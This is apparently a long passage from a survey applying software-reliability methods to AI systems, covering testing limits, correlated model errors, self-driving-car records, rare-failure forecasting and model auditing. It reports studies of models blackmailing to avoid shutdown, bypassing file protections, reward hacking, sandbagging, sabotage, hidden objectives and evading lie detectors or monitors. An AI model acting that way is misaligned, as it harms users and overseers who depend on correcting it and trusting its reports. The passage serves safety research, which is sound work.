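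Experts disagree about how much bad repairs matter. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that a faulty repair replaces one fault with another, and that after enough further use the same limit applies to the new one. Their argument concerns the long run, so it offers little reassurance if the new fault could cause a disaster before anyone finds it. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, so safety engineers can't ignore the possibility. In their later survey they add that the British nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new one, whose reliability has to be demonstrated from scratch. Under that rule, a model's earlier record would no longer count after retraining.

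The operating profile is unstable even for conventional software. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, studied a large operating system for two years after release and found that the mix of circumstances that turned faults into failures changed over time. Learned systems have far more varied uses. Zhao reports that in the evaluation for *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who drew 90% of their questions from the first set would get about 87% right answers, while a user who drew 90% from the second would get about 59%. People also give more capable models harder work and wider access, so the progress that developers want to measure changes the profile.

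Testers make the problem worse when they search for failures. Zhao likens this kind of testing to a driving lesson, in which the instructor repeats the manoeuvres a learner finds difficult, rather than a driving test. It is good for removing faults, but the results can't show how often users will encounter failures unless somebody corrects for the unusual mix of tasks. A growth curve fitted to the results of deliberate attacks on a model mostly reflects how the attackers have progressed.

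Testers of different models and at different companies are often not fully independent, because they rely on the same public benchmarks. Many also use language models to judge the answers, and Zhao warns that agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they share. A model that recognises tests may also hide the same fault from every team, and the overlap between the faults they find would then provide no information about the hidden one.

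Another assumption is that somebody notices each failure, though ordinary engineers seldom have to state it. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues of three families of language models. The versions that developers had trained to follow instructions were right more often, but they also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, some of which human participants overlooked. The number of recorded failures can therefore fall because the system has improved or because people miss more of its failures.

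The assumptions that faults can be counted and repaired cleanly seem the hardest to defend. With extra resources, developers can measure a changing profile and recruit testers who use different methods, but they have no agreed way to say where one fault in a model ends and another begins.

### Attempts since 2025

Researchers have recently adapted several of these methods to AI systems, but mostly to measure something other than the removal of faults from a model's behaviour. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) comes closest to the Goel-Okumoto formula. It describes an agent's work on a task as moves between states, such as planning or reading a tool's output, until the agent succeeds or fails for good. When failures are rare, the mathematics reduces to the Goel-Okumoto form, but the curve shows how an agent's chance of having finished a task rises with the number of steps it takes. In seven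 controlled sets of runs, the model predicted that chance to within about five percentage points on runs not used to fit it. This helps in choosing how long to let an agent work, but it doesn't show whether the next version will have fewer faults.

*Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) considers growth models for forecasting outages of machine-learning services, and notes their usual assumption that the number of defects is finite. Everyone notices an outage, so this application avoids the problem of silent faults.

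Developers can also estimate how much of real use a system has never encountered. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good-Turing estimation, a statistical method from 1953, to deployed machine-learning systems. In its simplest form, the chance that the next case will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past cases whose kind appeared exactly once. If 300 of 10,000 recorded requests were each the only one of their kind, about 3% of future requests will be of kinds not in the record. The result depends on how finely people sort requests into kinds, and a new kind of request won't necessarily cause a failure. But developers can still use the estimate to tell when their tests have covered too little.

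The most thorough test of the overlap method was on missing records of agents' actions. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) let real logging software lose records, then estimated the true number of actions from several incomplete logs. Theodoro excluded 23 of the 300 planned runs on integrity grounds. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the other 277 runs, or in 269 of 300 if the excluded runs count as misses. In separate simulations, the method failed without warning. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions invisible to one source, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, though it was barely wider than before. Matching records by what an action did, instead of by an exact identifier, reduced the success rate in one environment from 95% to 40%, and testers who compare descriptions of a model's faults have no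 exact identifiers to use.

Theodoro also cites two applications closer to fault counting. One estimated how complete a security audit was. The other used several language models to count wrong labels in a dataset. Its intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

Success in the main experiment depended on the third source being a different kind of evidence. The other two were logs of the agents' activity, while the third recorded the state in which the agents had left the system. With the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the same 277 runs.

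## How much testing before deployment can prove

Developers can also judge a system without counting its faults. They stop changing it, run it many times under realistic conditions and measure how often it fails. Even the best possible result, a long run with no failures, proves less than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with the same probability *p*, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it has passed them all, the highest failure rate that is still plausible is the one at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

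(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million tasks therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million.

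Anthropic searched its own transcripts and found break-ins in about one run in 69 million. The company would have needed about 206 million runs without a break-in to show before release that the rate was no higher.

Littlewood and Strigini cite an even stricter target from aviation, where systems in civil airliners must have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the target isn't excessive. But demonstrating it on a single machine would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

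Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for the first failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that fails about once in ten billion hours. The first failure would take an average of 114,155 years to appear with 10 copies running, and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than 10 copies of such a system.

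Language models are much easier to copy than flight computers. A developer who could afford to run a million copies at once would get through three billion hours of testing in about four months. Running enough tests is therefore less of an obstacle for AI than it was for aircraft. The harder problems are making the tests resemble real use, especially if the model can recognise them, and noticing every failure.

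Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. AI developers save time by having another model do the checking, but such checkers miss some failures. If a checker catches a share *c* of failures and misses the rest at random, *n* clean verdicts put the failure rate below 3/(*cn*). For the weaker monitor in *ImpossibleBench*, which caught 42% of the cheating, that bound is about 7/*n*. If the checker always misses a particular kind of failure, clean verdicts put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

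### When testing runs out

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a clean run. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. Anyone confident that it will run for a million hours must get most of that confidence from sources other than the test.

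The other sources of evidence, such as the developer's record and mathematical proof, are weaker than they look. If a method has produced ten systems and all of them succeeded, the same kind of calculation still gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. A proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, though Littlewood and Strigini expected the improvement to be modest.

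Extrapolating from debugging doesn't establish the required reliability either. Butler and Finelli fitted a reliability growth model to one experimental program and found that reaching the aviation target would require removing 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Very reliable software can exist. Some telephone switches have been extremely reliable, but people learned this by using them for decades. Testing before deployment can show only that a system is moderately reliable. Learned systems might therefore reach the conjecture's final stage, in which they become reliable, long before anyone can confirm it.

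Butler and Finelli thought the choice was either to accept lower reliability targets or to stop trying to demonstrate reliability by experiment, and they found neither option "very appealing". Aviation regulators in effect chose the second by certifying software on the basis of good development practice. They admitted in their guidance that no available method could give a trustworthy figure for the remaining errors.

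Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the wider system so that it does not need extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure are enough to support that figure. Engineers must get any further safety from separate mechanisms, preferably ones simple enough to analyse in isolation. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a limit on its permissions that ordinary software enforces whatever the agent decides.

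### Programs that fail together

Separate mechanisms help most when they fail independently. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in a million (*p* = 10⁻⁶), and the system follows the majority. If their failures are independent, at least two fail on only about three inputs in a trillion (3*p*²). Engineers could then build an extremely reliable system from parts they had tested only modestly.

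John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they had 27 students at two universities separately write programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed on those inputs, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

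Two or more of the students' programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Some students had made the same mistake in geometry, such as forgetting one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Programs written at different universities shared faults, and the version by the programmer with the most real-time experience had several in common with others.

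Programs written by people with nothing in common can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each of two programs independently fails on 10% of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one in a million. Instead, both fail on one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1²), which is 100 times as often.

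Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. Across a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them, and this mistake appeared in all three languages.

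Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program failed about 173 times. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but had almost no effect on the common one, so although about two-thirds of the groups never failed, the rest averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419.

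To allow for joint failures, testers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, and Butler and Finelli showed that this is as hard as testing the whole system. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. The testers might then assume that the programs fail independently and overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

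Littlewood and John Rushby found a partial way round this, which Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, extended to systems that must respond in real time. The system has two channels, one complex and well tested, the other simple enough that it may have no faults. If the first fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the second contains any fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. Engineers don't need to estimate how often the two fail together, but they need good grounds for the 1%. Nobody could currently give such grounds for a large language model, so the simple channel would have to be conventional software.

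### Language models that share mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check another, or take a vote among several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that they tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. So models may become less useful as checks on one another as they improve.

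Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel of models is worth. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel carries about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.391 on the main task, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, though nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. The standard of correctness was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

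A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of them, more than twice the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations predicted. No vote among these models could have got those problems right. However, the 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and an error in an official answer would also make every model appear wrong.

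Choosing a checker from a different company is an obvious remedy, but its effect seems to be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

of them. With *p* at 20%, independent models would both accept 4% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found about the same when they inferred the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from one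 family. Making each model more accurate would generally help more.

Testers who don't know the right answers can still find some errors that two models share. For example, they can ask each model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, each has made a mistake. But if both confidently say only that 61 is larger, these testers can't distinguish the shared error from agreement on the right answer.

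### The record of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have one of the longest public safety records of any learned system that can kill people. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock at the research organisation RAND calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

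Companies put the cars into service long before that and gathered the evidence on public roads. By September 2025, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had driven 127 million miles without a human at the wheel, less than half of Kalra and Paddock's distance. But injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to gather evidence about them. Waymo's researchers compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death.

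Waymo's faults mostly appeared in the order the conjecture predicts. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, because they incorrectly predicted how it would move while being towed at an odd angle. Both cars ran the same software, so the second was no more likely than the first to predict this correctly. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled the software of 444 cars. It issued more software recalls in 2024, after a car hit a utility pole, and in May 2025, after low-speed collisions with gates and chains. In December 2025, it recalled more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. That fault could have killed a child, and it became known after Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles.

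Cruise, a rival that belonged to General Motors, also had early warnings. Its cars stalled in traffic and got in the way of emergency vehicles. One ran into the back of a bus in March 2023. After another collided with a fire engine that August, California's regulator had Cruise halve its fleet in San Francisco.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after one, and dragged her about 20 feet. She was left seriously injured. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because the regulator concluded that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in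 December 2024.

Cruise's cars had milder failures before this severe one, and people acted on them. But fixing what caused the stalled cars or the collision with the bus would not have fixed the fault behind the dragging, which lay in a safety manoeuvre that was appropriate after most crashes but dangerous when a person was under the car. Milder failures came first for Cruise as a whole but not, as far as the public record shows, for this particular fault.

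Self-driving cars are also a favourable case for the conjecture. A crash is hard to miss, and American regulators require companies to report it. Researchers can compare the cars' accident rate with that of human drivers. Companies can keep the operating profile fairly stable by restricting the cars to certain cities and roads, and one car can harm only the people near it.

General-purpose models lack most of these advantages. Their users can give them almost any task, their failures may look like good work, and the human failure rate on the same task is often unknown. A model with a motivational fault might also have a reason to behave well only during tests, unlike a car. Even Waymo's figures pool miles from many software versions, which is reasonable only if updates rarely make the driving worse. A developer who replaces a model every few months with a much more capable one has less reason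 to assume the same about its updates.

### Predicting failures too rare to observe

Researchers have begun to look for ways to estimate rare failures without waiting for them. The most detailed attempt is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic. It starts from the fact that a model's answers to the same request vary, so a request that usually gets a safe answer might get a harmful one once in 10,000 tries. The team calls the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. Testers can work with this number even when every answer they have seen was safe.

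Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so the team studied how the highest probability grows as the number of requests increases. They converted each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). For the riskiest requests, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

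In a hypothetical example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has moved a quarter of the way to zero, from −4 to −3. If it moves a quarter of the remaining way with each further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 has a chance of about 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%.

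Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method did so 72% of the time. Underestimates matter because they give false reassurance.

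They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points when no instruction in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one. Developers most need forecasts in those cases.

A factor of ten is good accuracy for an event nobody has seen, but the method works only within narrow limits. The largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, while popular models answer billions of requests. The method also requires the small test and the later use to involve the same kinds of request, but attackers adapt to a model and ordinary users find new uses for it. Testers can forecast only behaviours they have thought of and can recognise.

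When an elicitation probability is very small, it can take millions of samples to see one harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces that number with importance sampling. Researchers make an unsafe version of the model, which often gives harmful answers, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to write it. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original's failure rate is then about one in 200,000, and estimating it takes only a modest number of samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) develops the same idea, on the grounds that with a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen often.

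The estimate will be too low if the original model fails in ways that the unsafe version seldom does. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building a second one. They use the model's internal activity to judge which unfinished answers are likely to end in the failure, and take more of their samples from those.

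A related problem is estimating how often inputs will trigger a given output. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), an earlier method often found no inputs that triggered the rarest outputs, so it returned an estimate of zero. A developer who trusted that estimate would conclude that the failure could not happen.

### Releasing in stages

Because testing can't rule out rare failures, developers often release a system to a small group first and widen access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a fault causes a failure once in 100,000 uses, and engineers need three days to notice it and withdraw the system. With ten million uses a day, a full release would produce about 300 failures in that time, while a release to 1% of users would produce about three.

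Staged release limits the number of failures but doesn't prevent the first one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system with 1,000 failure-free uses and no other evidence about its reliability has only a 10% chance of reaching 10,000 uses without a failure. A developer who multiplies use by ten at each stage should therefore expect failures. This is acceptable when a failure means a sycophantic answer or a dented car, but not when a single failure could be catastrophic.

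Staged release also works only if somebody recognises the failures during the early stages. The trial users of OpenAI's GPT-4o update did not recognise that it was sycophantic. The first users may also not be typical. A fault that appears only when people give an agent access to their bank accounts won't show up among users who are just trying it out.

Littlewood and Strigini thought that a long series of small improvements could in principle make even a very reliable product trustworthy, if each version stayed in use long enough to build a convincing record. They doubted that this would work for complex software, where a small change can have large effects. AI companies make this approach harder still by releasing new models every few months, often before the previous one has much of a record.

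Forecasting could make the early stages more informative. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real requests while a model is in use. If it rises towards a dangerous level, the developer can stop expanding deployment before the first harmful answer. Because the requests come from actual users, the forecast depends less on guessing how people will use the model.

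## How faults in trained models are diagnosed and repaired

Withdrawing a faulty system stops it from failing again, but the correctability claim depends on developers being able to repair it. Programmers repair conventional software by reproducing a failure, finding its cause, making a change and checking that nothing else has broken. Developers of trained models follow the same steps, but each step is less certain.

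### Reproducing the failure

Developers often try to reproduce a failure by building a similar situation, but a capable model may recognise it as a test. The method in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from a real coding session instead. An auditing model takes over partway through and steers the next few turns towards a situation that might bring out the fault. A judge then assesses only what the tested agent does after the takeover. Two of the tested models never bypassed file protections when a written instruction banned it, but Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, still did.

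Sometimes developers suspect a fault but don't know what triggers it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let training change only a small random share *p* of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up from fewer weights than one that doesn't. Their measure is

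R = e(*p*) / e(1)

where e(*p*) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after this limited training, and e(1) is how strongly it does so when training can change all the adjustable weights.

An earlier search had found prompts that led the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it had run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With *p* at 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0 for the other two behaviours. The auditor still has to think of the behaviour first, and Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

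### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers test how well auditors can identify the cause of strange behaviour through auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask others to find it. For one such game in 2025, Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. The habits all came from one objective, to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, and Anthropic had trained the model to keep that objective secret.

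*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors discovered the model's objective. Those three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it requests. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that teams could fail even after tens of researcher-hours.

Anthropic later gave AI agents the same task. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent, with tools for searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity, succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers also used this task while developing them.

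The tools that worked best helped auditors trace the odd habits back to the training data. In practice, the responsible data may be very rare, or the habits may not come from any particular data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool for such cases. One copy of a model turns activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, into a written explanation. A second copy reconstructs the activations from the explanation alone, and training rewards accuracy. Without the training data, an auditor using this tool found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for an auditor with other tools.

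The tool's explanations sometimes contain invented details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and checks them by other methods. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, a fault that nobody had planted, and the explanations also helped researchers find the training data that caused it.

Results from a single auditing game may not hold for other faults. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent that could only chat with the models identified 35.5% of the behaviours. The best extra tool, which had the model continue a wide variety of plain texts, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group, the agent identified an average of 22.2% across tools, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than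 about two percentage points.

Some tools made the agent worse. One altered the models' activations to make the models more honest, but they then often reported faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. The study didn't measure false alarms directly. The agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right, even if the other nine were wrong.

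Anthropic has also tested the audit it carries out before releasing a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained three models to sabotage its work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores revealed only one saboteur. It had found clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when summarising thousands of them. The saboteurs did not try to hide, and two harmless models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

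*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of whether people can recognise sabotaged research. With a high threshold for suspicion, human auditors caught 51% of sabotaged projects and wrongly flagged 31% of the others. With a lower threshold, they caught 82% and wrongly flagged 73%. If one project in 100 were sabotaged, the higher threshold would produce about 60 false alarms for each real case caught.

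It is hard to say how these results apply to faults that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers usually plant behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, and that a tool's success may depend on how they plant them. Hindsight can also make a tool look better than it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where some models deliberately underperformed on tests, researchers tried several promising techniques only after they knew which models were underperforming.

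### Tracing misalignment to internal features

Researchers at OpenAI came closer to a real diagnosis when they studied emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned on a narrow training task spreads to unrelated ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts.

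Wang and colleagues compared 2.1 million features before and after the bad training and selected 1,000 whose activity had risen. They then strengthened or weakened each one to see whether this changed the model's behaviour. This narrowed the list to ten. The most influential feature responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them.

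This suggests why a narrow fault spreads. While learning to predict text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains. Training on bad advice strengthens its imitation of villains, because that makes bad advice more likely, and villains' other habits become more likely too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and linked them to web texts about villains and domination.

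The toxic-persona feature also gave an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of training examples were bad, while the standard test still found no misalignment. Among the models Wang and colleagues examined, the change in the feature's activity separated misaligned models from the others without error.

Such comparisons can also produce false alarms. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a feature that seems to appear during fine-tuning may have existed before in a slightly different form, and its presence doesn't prove that the model uses it. This is why researchers also strengthen and weaken features to test whether the model uses them.

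Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy. They already knew about the bad behaviour, had questions that reliably produced it, and could compare the model before and after a short period of fine-tuning. Even without the questions about misalignment, the toxic persona feature was among the 100 features that had grown most, so auditors might have found it by inspecting those one by one. The researchers don't know whether the second step, finding out which features cause harm, would work for an unknown fault.

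### What each repair changes

Developers can act on a fault in the training process, in the finished model or in the software around it.

| Repair | Cause or symptom? | How the fault could return |
|---|---|---|
| Going back to an earlier version | Symptom: the training process stays the same | The next model learns from the same data and rewards |
| Filtering training data | Cause, if the filter finds the harmful data | Examples slip through, or other data teach the same habit |
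| Correcting the reward | Cause, for models trained afterwards | Another reward has a similar flaw |
| Further fine-tuning | Often only the symptom | Later training or an unfamiliar situation revives it |
| External safeguards | Symptom | The model finds a way round them |

The quickest repair is to go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Side effects are also easiest to check for with this repair, because the old version's behavior in use is already known. But users lose the update's improvements, and developers who want to keep them still have to find the cause of the fault.

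Filtering can look more successful than it is. In OpenAI's experiments, misalignment became measurable when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Developers who cut the share of bad code from 75% to 5% would see the misalignment score fall to zero, although the toxic persona would still be more active than normal. Filtering also has to happen before training, so developers who discover bad data afterwards must train again or try to undo its effect.

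Correcting a flawed reward can greatly reduce reward hacking. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models on the same tasks, one with a correct reward and one with a flawed reward. In coding, the flawed reward went to programs that passed some but not all of the tests. On average, 87% of answers from models trained with flawed rewards counted as reward hacking, compared with 5% from models trained with correct ones. Most of that 5% were probably ordinary mistakes, because any program that passed only some of the tests counted. However, the researchers had designed the flaws themselves, so they knew exactly what to correct.

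Further fine-tuning takes much less compute than repeating the original training. Wang and colleagues took the model they had misaligned with insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the score to 0.5%, but the model repaired this way was more likely to go on writing insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours didn't fully return to their original levels. The health examples seem to have suppressed the broader misalignment without removing the tendency to write insecure code that it came from.

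Kane and colleagues' method might help to distinguish suppression from removal, because a suppressed behaviour should come back more easily than one the model never learned. The method distinguished seven models with planted behaviours from the model they were built on, even after the seven were trained not to confess to those behaviours. Kane and colleagues did not use it to check repairs.

In 2026 Anthropic had Claude models devise further training to repair ten kinds of alignment failure in other models. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The researchers rejected methods that harmed the repaired model's general abilities, and found that the best ones still worked on benchmarks Claude had not seen and on larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 also closed 65% of the gap in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 within 60 hours,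 close to the 72% achieved by the released version.

These checks for side effects were unusually thorough, but they covered only abilities the researchers had chosen in advance. Anthropic also did not test whether the repairs survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a serious gap because such training can reward the old behaviour again. The repairs themselves had faults too. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts of Claude's work.

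Developers can add external safeguards without changing the model, such as limiting an agent's permissions, blocking dangerous requests or having another program review its work. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a combination of safety training, behavioural tests, code review and monitoring of the model's reasoning. A filter can block harmless work, so developers have to check how often it does.

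*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviewed the first 15 incidents in a live agent system to see whether the system's existing audit could have prevented them. The audit could not have fully prevented any of them, and it did not cover the type of problem involved in 12. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 kinds of incident from recurring. Engineers may therefore become good at preventing faults they have seen before but remain poor at predicting new ones.

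New kinds of failure keep appearing in trained models. In 2025 Anthropic reported experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Some of these may have existed earlier without anyone testing for them.

### Training against a detector

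Developers can try to repair a model by lowering its reward whenever a detector flags bad behaviour. But training then favours misbehaviour that the detector misses, much as RLHF favours faults that human raters overlook.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a case in which hurried labellers prefer a pleasing lie unless a detector warns them. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share *d* of lies, the average lie is worth

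2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*

This is less than the 1 point for honesty whenever *d* is above one third, so even a mediocre detector is good enough if it catches more than a third of every kind of lie. But suppose it catches 90% of lies overall and only 10% of those phrased in a certain way. The average lie is then worth −0.7 points, while one phrased in that way is worth 1.7. If the model produces that phrasing during training, training will favour it over honesty, and the detector's good record on ordinary lies will no longer apply.

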